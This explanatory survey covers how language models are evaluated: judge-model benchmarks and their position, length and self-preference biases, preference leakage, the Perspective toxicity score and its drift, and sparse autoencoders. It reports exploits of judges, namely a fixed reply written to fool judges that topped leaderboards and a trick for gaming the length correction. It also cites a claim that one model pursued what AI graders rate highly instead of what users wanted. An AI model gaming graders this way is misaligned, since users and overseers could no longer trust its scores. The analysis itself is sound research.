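COMET-Kiwi was the most accurate for translations into Chinese and almost level with the best for translations into German. It was the least accurate for translations into English, and its average over the four columns, 68, was below those of the other two. The result supports including a small specialised metric among the baselines, but doesn't show that such a metric could replace a large model.

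He also tried the reverse, giving large language models a test designed for metrics. The models judged whether an article supported its summary, following the same instructions as human annotators. Their answers had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for an older metric trained on the same kind of data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human annotators agreed on only 73%. If the two models rely on the same cues, checking one against the other will miss the errors they share.

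Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods, data and tests but to keep the roles of metric and reward model separate. A metric should have a standard definition, so that a score means the same thing in different organisations. A company's reward model has to reflect that company's rules, for example about which requests a chatbot should refuse, so its scores don't transfer to other organisations, and it may do poorly on a public benchmark even if it suits its purpose. Optimisation pushes a system towards unusual text that the reward model scores wrongly, so a reward model is least reliable as a judge of the system trained on it. Gehrmann also fears that if the fields merged completely, a few benchmarks would determine what everyone optimises.

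He does want evaluation researchers to copy one habit from their colleagues, who abandon old models as soon as better ones appear. Doing the same with metrics would have retired BLEU years earlier, though researchers would then have had to keep the outputs of earlier systems and rescore them with each new metric.

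## Judge-model ratings: from simulated annotators to leaderboards

Unlike a reward model, which has to learn from thousands of human comparisons before it can score anything, a judge model needs only a prompt. Developers show a capable chatbot a question and two answers and ask which is better, or ask it to mark a single answer out of ten. They can use the verdicts as training data, as a quick check during development or as a public ranking. BLEU took about four years to go from development check to published standard, while the judge-model benchmark AlpacaEval took less than one.

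### Simulated annotators

Stanford researchers released *AlpacaFarm* in May 2023 to make research on preference learning affordable. Comparing training methods requires human labels to train each model and more to test it. The Stanford team paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and $242 to test each finished model. Prompting OpenAI's models to simulate the annotators cut the cost of 1,000 comparisons from $300 to $12 for evaluation and $6 for training data.

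To check the simulation, the researchers hired 16 of 34 candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, selecting those who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The simulated evaluator matched the majority vote of three people in 65% of comparisons, and another person matched it in 66%. The simulation therefore agreed with the majority about as often as one more crowdworker did, but this comparison covers only crowdworkers selected for sharing the researchers' preferences.

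The team also tested whether experiments in simulation lead to the same conclusions as experiments with people. They trained models by several methods, once with simulated labels and simulated evaluation, and once with human labels and human evaluation. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 when some existing models were included, and 0.94 among only the models the team had trained.

This supports using the simulation to choose a training method. To test separately whether simulated labels can replace human ones in training the final model, the researchers had people compare the trained models' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

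| Source of the preference labels | Comparisons won, judged by people |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random errors | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The 13 error-prone annotators simulated overoptimisation better but were useless as a source of training data. Labels from one consistent GPT-4 prompt gave about half the improvement that human labels did.

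### From development check to leaderboard

AlpacaFarm's evaluator became AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with the same 805 test instructions. AlpacaFarm had combined instructions from five public collections to resemble what people typed into an online demo of Stanford's Alpaca model. For each instruction, a judge model compares the new model's answer with a fixed baseline answer and gives a probability that the new one is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges the comparisons.

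Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the original AlpacaEval was a development metric. Its designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because the people in their data also preferred longer answers and a bias that people share is acceptable in a simulation of them. Outside teams then submitted more than 100 models to the leaderboard, and it became clear that a model could gain far more from the judge's biases than it probably would have from human annotators' biases.

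Papers on training methods reported AlpacaEval results as evidence of progress. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several variants of preference training, describes the benchmark as "fast, cheap, replicable, and validated against 20K human annotations". Those annotations couldn't show how accurately the judge would score models whose developers took the leaderboard into account.

### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

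*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested judge models more thoroughly. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues also had judge models vote on 3,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

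| | AlpacaFarm | MT-Bench, first question | Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges | 16 crowdworkers | 58, mostly graduate students | users at 2,114 internet addresses |
| Agreement between judge model and people | 65% | 85% | 87% |
| Agreement among people | 66% | 81% | not measured |

The MT-Bench and Arena figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. Excluding ties therefore removes every case in which GPT-4 contradicted itself. On the first questions, this removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time.

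Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, so many of the comparisons were easy. Developers usually compare systems that are much closer. AlpacaFarm's 65% is probably lower partly because its preference data paired answers from the same small model.

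GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. This can happen because individual votes are noisy, and a judge can do well by predicting the majority. Suppose each person sides with the majority 89.4% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.894² + 0.106² = 81% of cases, while a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen person in 89.4%. In this simple model, GPT-4's 85% was good but below the maximum.

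One of the team's training experiments suggests that MT-Bench measures style more than knowledge. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations that chatbot users had shared online raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its MMLU exam score only from 35.2 to 37.3. With 77 times as much text, the model scored 47.1 on MMLU but only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of benchmark.

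### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question and asked each judge to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. Judging every pair in both orders mostly solves the problem but requires twice as many judgments.

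To test whether judges favored longer answers, they chose 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the reworded copy before the original. The longer answers contained no new information, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23, while GPT-4 preferred two.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because nobody can change an answer's author without also changing its style or quality. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether models favour their own answers.

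Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo gave it only 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave the other three models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so perhaps half of the 13-point difference was self-preference. All three judges put the five models in the same order, and Mistral Large ranked itself below Claude 3 Opus. Self-preference of this size wouldn't hide a large difference in quality, but it could easily reverse the order of two models that are close.

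Judges also make mistakes that swapping the order can't fix. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, found that a GPT-4o judge scored 57% overall and between 51% and 75% depending on the category.

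### The length correction in AlpacaEval 2

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length with a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. It predicts the log-odds that the judge will prefer the new model's answer:

log-odds = (model) + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + (instruction)

The first term is how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general. The last reflects how hard each instruction is for the baseline. In the middle term, φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this model. The function tanh flattens out at large values, so a moderately longer answer gets most of the benefit that a very long one would. The correction has three steps:

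1. Fit the formula to the judge's existing verdicts.
2. Set the length difference to zero and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

Suppose a model's general term is −0.6, φ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds on an average instruction are −0.6 + 0.76 = 0.16, which gives a win probability of 54%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.6 and the probability is 35%, so the model's apparent advantage over the baseline came from its longer answers.

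To test the correction, the researchers told models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
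| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Before the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo could beat its own normal answers 64.3% of the time by writing longer ones. The correction removed nearly all of that gain, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 5 points. Some of the remaining gain may reflect better answers, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. The regression can't separate useful length from padding. It estimates which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long, which is a fair comparison only for someone who doesn't want longer answers.

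On the corrected leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that these models had exploited the length bias, perhaps without their developers intending it, because reward models also favour long answers.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep the answers that did well against the baseline and cut the rest to a few characters. A simple regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%.

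Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any benchmark tested. The improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Many of the 38 models also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as it did for BLEU in 2002.

Arena-Hard, another benchmark from 2024, also relied on Chatbot Arena for validation. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes how Arena-Hard's makers picked 500 hard prompts from the Arena and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of another GPT-4 version. They reported that Arena-Hard's results matched human votes better than other common automatic benchmarks did.

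Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed that a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question could reach the top of AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. They had written the reply to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and the length correction didn't prevent the high scores.

Anyone would have rejected that reply at once. The correlations with Chatbot Arena were still correct for the models researchers had tested, but those models' outputs had all been attempts to answer the question. Validating a judge on ordinary answers doesn't show how it will rate text written to fool it. A leaderboard's organisers could have caught this particular cheat by reading a few of the top entry's answers.

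### Judge models in training

Developers have used judge models in training from the start. *FairJudge* (2026) describes them as a practical method for both evaluation and preference-based alignment. In the simplest arrangement, a model writes two answers, the judge picks one, and developers train the model on those choices. Translation developers have also used a judge's scores directly as a reward.

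Rubric-based rewards give the judge a narrower task. Experts or another model write a checklist for each question. The checklist for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care if certain symptoms are present, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for plain language. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An answer that meets the first and third gets 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed this method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for subjects in which no program can check the answer.

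Specific criteria reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward long or polished answers. But the reward doesn't reflect faults that the checklist omits, and a vague criterion such as "is helpful" allows the same biases again. A model may also learn to satisfy graders instead of users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. He offers no measurement, and the behavior may not come from OpenAI's training.

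### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one. If they then use the large model as the judge, the small model may score well because it has picked up the judge's style. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage in their 2025 paper of the same name. It can occur when the judge is the model that wrote the training data, when one descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family, such as GPT. It is a form of metric interference that can occur even if the developers didn't optimise any score.

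Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included text from other companies' models. The three large models then judged the copies against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

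Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student, the copy trained on its answers. Suppose a judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and the first judge is 10 points above it, so the first judge's score is 10/50, or 20%. Li and colleagues average this score over the two judges. The table gives the mean for both benchmarks.

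| The two judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The highest single score was 37.1%, for GPT-4o and Gemini judging the Qwen students on Arena-Hard. If both judges were equally biased, each would have given its own student about 69% of the wins and the other's student 31%. A bias that large is more than enough to decide which of two similar models ranks higher.

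Every large score in the table involves Gemini. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 come from different companies, yet neither favoured its own student much more than the other did. The two may rate similar answers highly. If so, a developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers and chose LLaMA as an independent judge would get the same inflated result, even though the leakage score would be close to zero. The main experiment also had no human votes, so it shows that the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is closer to human opinion.

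Leakage increased with the share of model-written text in the training data and was worst on subjective questions. It was also worse in the smallest students, perhaps because they learn little from the training answers except repeated surface features such as formatting. The judges had trouble recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify those answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Outsiders can't easily check for it either, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

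### Judging research proposals

A graduate student can usually assess answers to MT-Bench's questions. AI companies would also like models to judge research, for which there is often no right answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The models tested were far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, but none reached the 85% agreement that GPT-4 had achieved on MT-Bench.

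The other models scored as low as 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even Fable 5 barely beat chance. It did so only at its highest reasoning setting, and at its lowest it scored 48%.

Reliable human labels for the test were hard to get. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Their initial ratings agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which was too low to test a judge model against. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. Agreement rose to 68% among ratings given with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only those ratings, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale, so the 77% measures agreement on the clearest cases.

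Misreadings accounted for 17% of the disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Better instructions to a judge model could prevent misreadings but wouldn't settle the other two kinds of disagreement.

The models also showed familiar biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Claude had written each proposal in response to a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the researchers could test this on only 18 pairs. Showing the models examples of past ratings sometimes led them to look for techniques that particular researchers liked.

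Expert opinion is a proxy for whether a project will succeed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites evidence that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone carries them out. Its benchmark therefore uses recorded outcomes to decide which of two directions was better. The paper also reports that improving an agent's judgement made it more successful at its tasks. Since expert judgements can be wrong, part of the gap on TASTE could be the experts' error. Outcomes can't easily settle this, because the value of a proposal about the risks of future AI systems may not be clear for years.

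Peer review is another source of labels. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The test is much larger than TASTE, but it measures whether a method is sound, not whether the project is worth doing.

### The case for judges

Without a judge model, changes to a system would often go unevaluated. Nobody can run a public vote on Chatbot Arena after every change, and even AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers cost 25 times as much as its simulated evaluator. Judge models are also more consistent than people. In AlpacaFarm's tests, a new verdict from the single GPT-4 prompt differed from the majority of three other verdicts about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human annotators.

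A judge model can also explain its verdict. When human raters on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included points they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

In some specialised fields, judge models now agree with experts about as well as any available alternative does. Among the metrics compared on WMT's 2026 translation data, a judge model agreed best with human ratings. For HealthBench, its 2025 test of health advice, OpenAI had doctors write detailed criteria for each conversation and used GPT-4.1 to check answers against them. The model's decisions matched doctors' decisions about as well as doctors agreed with one another. But the doctors who wrote the criteria had already worked out what a good answer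 should contain, which the safety researchers in TASTE found hardest to agree on.

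## Toxicity scores: a comment-moderation tool that became a safety benchmark

Perspective API is a free online service that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help newspapers and websites moderate their comment sections. By 2020 researchers were using its scores to measure whether language models produced harmful text, and they soon used the same scores to train models that produced less of it.

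### A tool for moderators

Perspective grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowdworkers label over 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, then trained a classifier that did as well as three crowdworkers combined. Perspective was trained in a similar way, on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other sites, with the toxic ones marked by crowdworkers. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. By the 2022 rebuild described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), the training data had grown to 38 million records.

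The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. According to Jigsaw, the *New York Times* used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should look at first and to approve those most likely to pass a manual review.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) lists supporting human moderators and giving feedback to commenters as intended uses of the classifier, and rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals. It also shows that the first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Jigsaw's researchers had found that harmless sentences like "I am a gay man" got high scores, and they retrained the classifier to reduce the problem. A moderator can correct such a mistake by reading the comment, but a benchmark that averages thousands of scores doesn't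 include that check.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, wanted to know how often language models produce toxic text, including when the user has written nothing offensive. They had far too much text for people to rate, so they used Perspective:

1. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale.
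2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt.
3. A language model continued each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time.
4. Perspective scored every continuation.

The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%.

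Both numbers are based on the worst of 25 attempts, so they are much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If every prompt carried the same risk, a model that wrote something toxic in 2.6% of attempts would have a 48% chance of doing so at least once in 25, because 1 − 0.974²⁵ = 0.48.

A footnote describes the human check, in which three of the authors judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents (correlation 0.83) but only 80% of the outputs (correlation 0.65). Perspective was therefore already less accurate on machine-written text, even from a model that nobody had optimised to lower the score.

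The score may also not have measured the right thing. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) points out that Perspective concerns harm to readers who might leave a discussion, whereas many language-model benchmarks concern harm to the people a text describes. Perspective also has to balance moderation against commenters' freedom of speech, a protection that language models don't have. It learned from online comments, so its scores may mean little for text of a very different length, topic or style.

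RealToxicityPrompts became widely used anyway. *DecodingTrust* (2023) calls it "the standard benchmark", and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites GPT-4's 0.73% rate of toxic output on these prompts as evidence that the model had become safer.

### The same score in training

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Filtering removes documents that score above a threshold. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) instead kept the documents and added their scores to the training text, so that developers could later prompt the model for non-toxic text.

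Others used the score as a reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning on RealToxicityPrompts and rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the Perspective score of the text so far. The average worst score among four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the reward came only at the end. Perplexity, their proxy for fluency, hardly changed. People evaluated the models in the paper's question-answering experiment, but the detoxification results came only from automatic metrics. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) also used Perspective for both training and evaluation, with 1 minus its score as the reward. Using the same metric for both is a form of metric interference, so the scores don't measure how much of the gain readers would notice.

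### Human ratings after detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did ask people. The DeepMind team started from a language model with 1.4 billion weights and tried three methods, alone and together:

- They filtered the training data with Perspective at three thresholds. The strictest removed every document scoring above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents.
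- They filtered the outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a program kept the first that a second toxicity classifier considered safe, or else the least toxic of the four.
- They steered the model with PPLM, a method that shifts its internal activations towards text that a small classifier predicts to be non-toxic.

They filtered the outputs with a separate classifier to avoid filtering and evaluating with the same tool. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

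| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

Annotators then rated 300 continuations from each version tested, with at least three people rating each text. The researchers included extra high-scoring texts, which had become rare, and weighted the results to compensate. Human toxicity ratings also fell, mostly in step with the automatic scores, so the optimisation had worked.

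Among continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification got stronger. With the strongest detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective flagged as likely toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Some of this would happen even if the classifier had no particular bias. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, so three out of four texts with a score of 0.75 there are toxic. If detoxification makes toxic text rarer without changing what toxic and harmless texts look like, then by Bayes's rule the proportion of texts with that score that are toxic falls to 25% when one text in ten is toxic overall, and to 3% when one in a hundred is. A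 classifier good enough to detect the first large improvements can therefore be useless for measuring later ones. But the frequency of one identity term also suggests a systematic error, and a developer who kept lowering the score could end up removing harmless mentions of gay people.

The training filter had already made the model worse at some kinds of text. Its average loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss increased more on text about actresses than actors, on text about marginalised ethnic groups than European Americans, and on tweets in African-American English than in English associated with white Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for other models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering also makes models worse at recognising toxicity, which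 matters to anyone who wants to build a moderation tool from a filtered model.

Loss can also miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much output filtering can raise it. If a filter discarded nine out of ten 100-token texts about women, the loss on those texts would rise by at most ln(10)/100, or about 0.023, per token. Bias is therefore possible even when the gap in loss between groups is small, though a large gap is evidence of it.

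Last, the researchers used tweets as prompts. Perspective still scored the filtered model's output as toxic more often after tweets in African-American English (22% of prompts, compared with 14%). Human raters saw no clear difference, though they rated only 100 outputs for each combination of model and dialect.

### Updates without notice

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective to correct biases and keep up with new slang. Moderators need these updates, but for researchers they meant that the same text could get a different score a few months later. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Only about 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale were still there.

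They then rescored the published outputs of the 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and had been running for only about six months. Results on the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd without any change to its outputs.

Papers on detoxification had a related problem. Authors often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers, so a new method scored with a newer, more lenient version of Perspective looked better than it was. One method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later the same outputs scored 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the drop. When they also rescored the competing methods, UDDIA compared less well with them than it had in the original paper.

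BLEU scores also varied with the settings, but anyone who knew the settings could reproduce them, whereas Perspective's users couldn't go back to an old version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, and that benchmarks like HELM keep a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the organisers know they have to rescore everything.

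### The case for a shared, imperfect measure

HELM's creators knew about many of these problems when they chose Perspective. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that they preferred it to newer and possibly better classifiers because other researchers had studied it thoroughly and its limitations were well known. They also released every model's outputs so that others could apply a different measure, and Pozzobon and colleagues used those outputs to detect the drift.

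This is a reasonable defence. Without a common score, each laboratory would have tested its own models in its own way, and Welbl's human ratings confirm that the early falls in the score reflected real improvement. Conclusions sometimes hold under a different classifier too. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its evaluation with an open-weight classifier because Perspective's scores can change, and got the same relative results. Such a check is weaker if the second classifier was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, as Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was.

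The defence works best for comparing ordinary models at one point in time. It doesn't cover comparisons across years, or models whose developers trained on the score. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when Perspective both filters the training data and grades the resulting model, Perspective's errors can improve the model's score. If the filter removes harmless text in a minority dialect, for example, the model writes less of it and receives a lower toxicity score.

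### The shutdown and the replacements

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with migration. Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models.

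Researchers still use the prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) used 1,199 difficult ones for one of its two main tests of detoxification. But a test of how a model continues web text is poorly suited to chatbots. *DecodingTrust* had already reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined some of the prompts, and a chatbot that declined all of them would score almost perfectly on toxicity.

Developers now report how models respond to disallowed requests instead of how toxic their text is. OpenAI's evaluations hub describes an automatic grader that checks whether answers to requests for disallowed content are unsafe, along with tests for excessive refusals. The company's 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports improvements in both handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Measuring both improves on a toxicity score because a model can't do well on both by refusing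 everything. The grader also applies the developer's own rules about acceptable answers, whereas a toxicity score predicts whether readers would find a comment rude.

The new target is not clearly better validated. *TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a judge model to avoid depending on a service that may change, but a company-hosted judge model can change too. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the available classifiers and found none that both has a fixed, citable version and states exactly what it measures and where that measure stops applying. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, is free and has a name that always points to the latest model, much like Perspective. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harm, but users rarely keep careful records of the prompts that contain this definition.

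*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that few studies test several safety benchmarks and models together, so little is known about how much results depend on a benchmark's setup. Perspective's faults are known largely because Jigsaw published its training datasets, model cards and bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues know of no comparable evidence for Perspective's closed competitors.

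## Sparse autoencoders: when the terms of a loss measure interpretability

The numbers discussed so far measure what a model predicts or writes, but interpretability researchers also want to know what happens inside it. At each layer, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each position in a list is a neuron, and many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

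A possible explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept would then be a particular combination of neurons, called a direction. Concepts would rarely interfere with each other because any one text involves only a few of them. Researchers call these directions features. If they could find them, they could see which concepts a model was using and watch for dangerous ones.

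### Reconstruction error and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such features. Its first half, the encoder, converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train the autoencoder, without any labels, to lower this loss:

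loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, which are never negative. Researchers choose λ to set how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

The two terms conflict even in the simplest case. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, consider an autoencoder with a single feature whose correct strength is 1, with λ also set to 1. At strength a, the loss is (1 − a)² + a. Perfect reconstruction gives a loss of 1, but the loss is lowest at a strength of 1/2, where it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The autoencoder therefore learns to understate the feature's strength, an error called shrinkage. With λ at 0.2, the loss would be lowest at a strength of 0.9.

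A lower loss can also mean features that are harder to understand. Suppose a text about pigs activates a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction, each at strength 1 and at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with one feature for each concept reconstructs this perfectly and has a penalty of 2λ. Another autoencoder might combine both directions in its pig feature and have a mammal feature that fires for every mammal except pigs. It reconstructs the text equally well with one feature at strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Anyone who used its mammal feature to find texts about mammals would miss the ones about pigs, a problem researchers call feature absorption.

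### How the loss became a standard

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and analysed one set of 4,096 features in detail. They looked for a number they could use to judge whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss is used in most of machine learning, but reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They used reconstruction error as one guide, and also inspected the features, checked how often each one fired, and experimented on toy models whose true features they knew.

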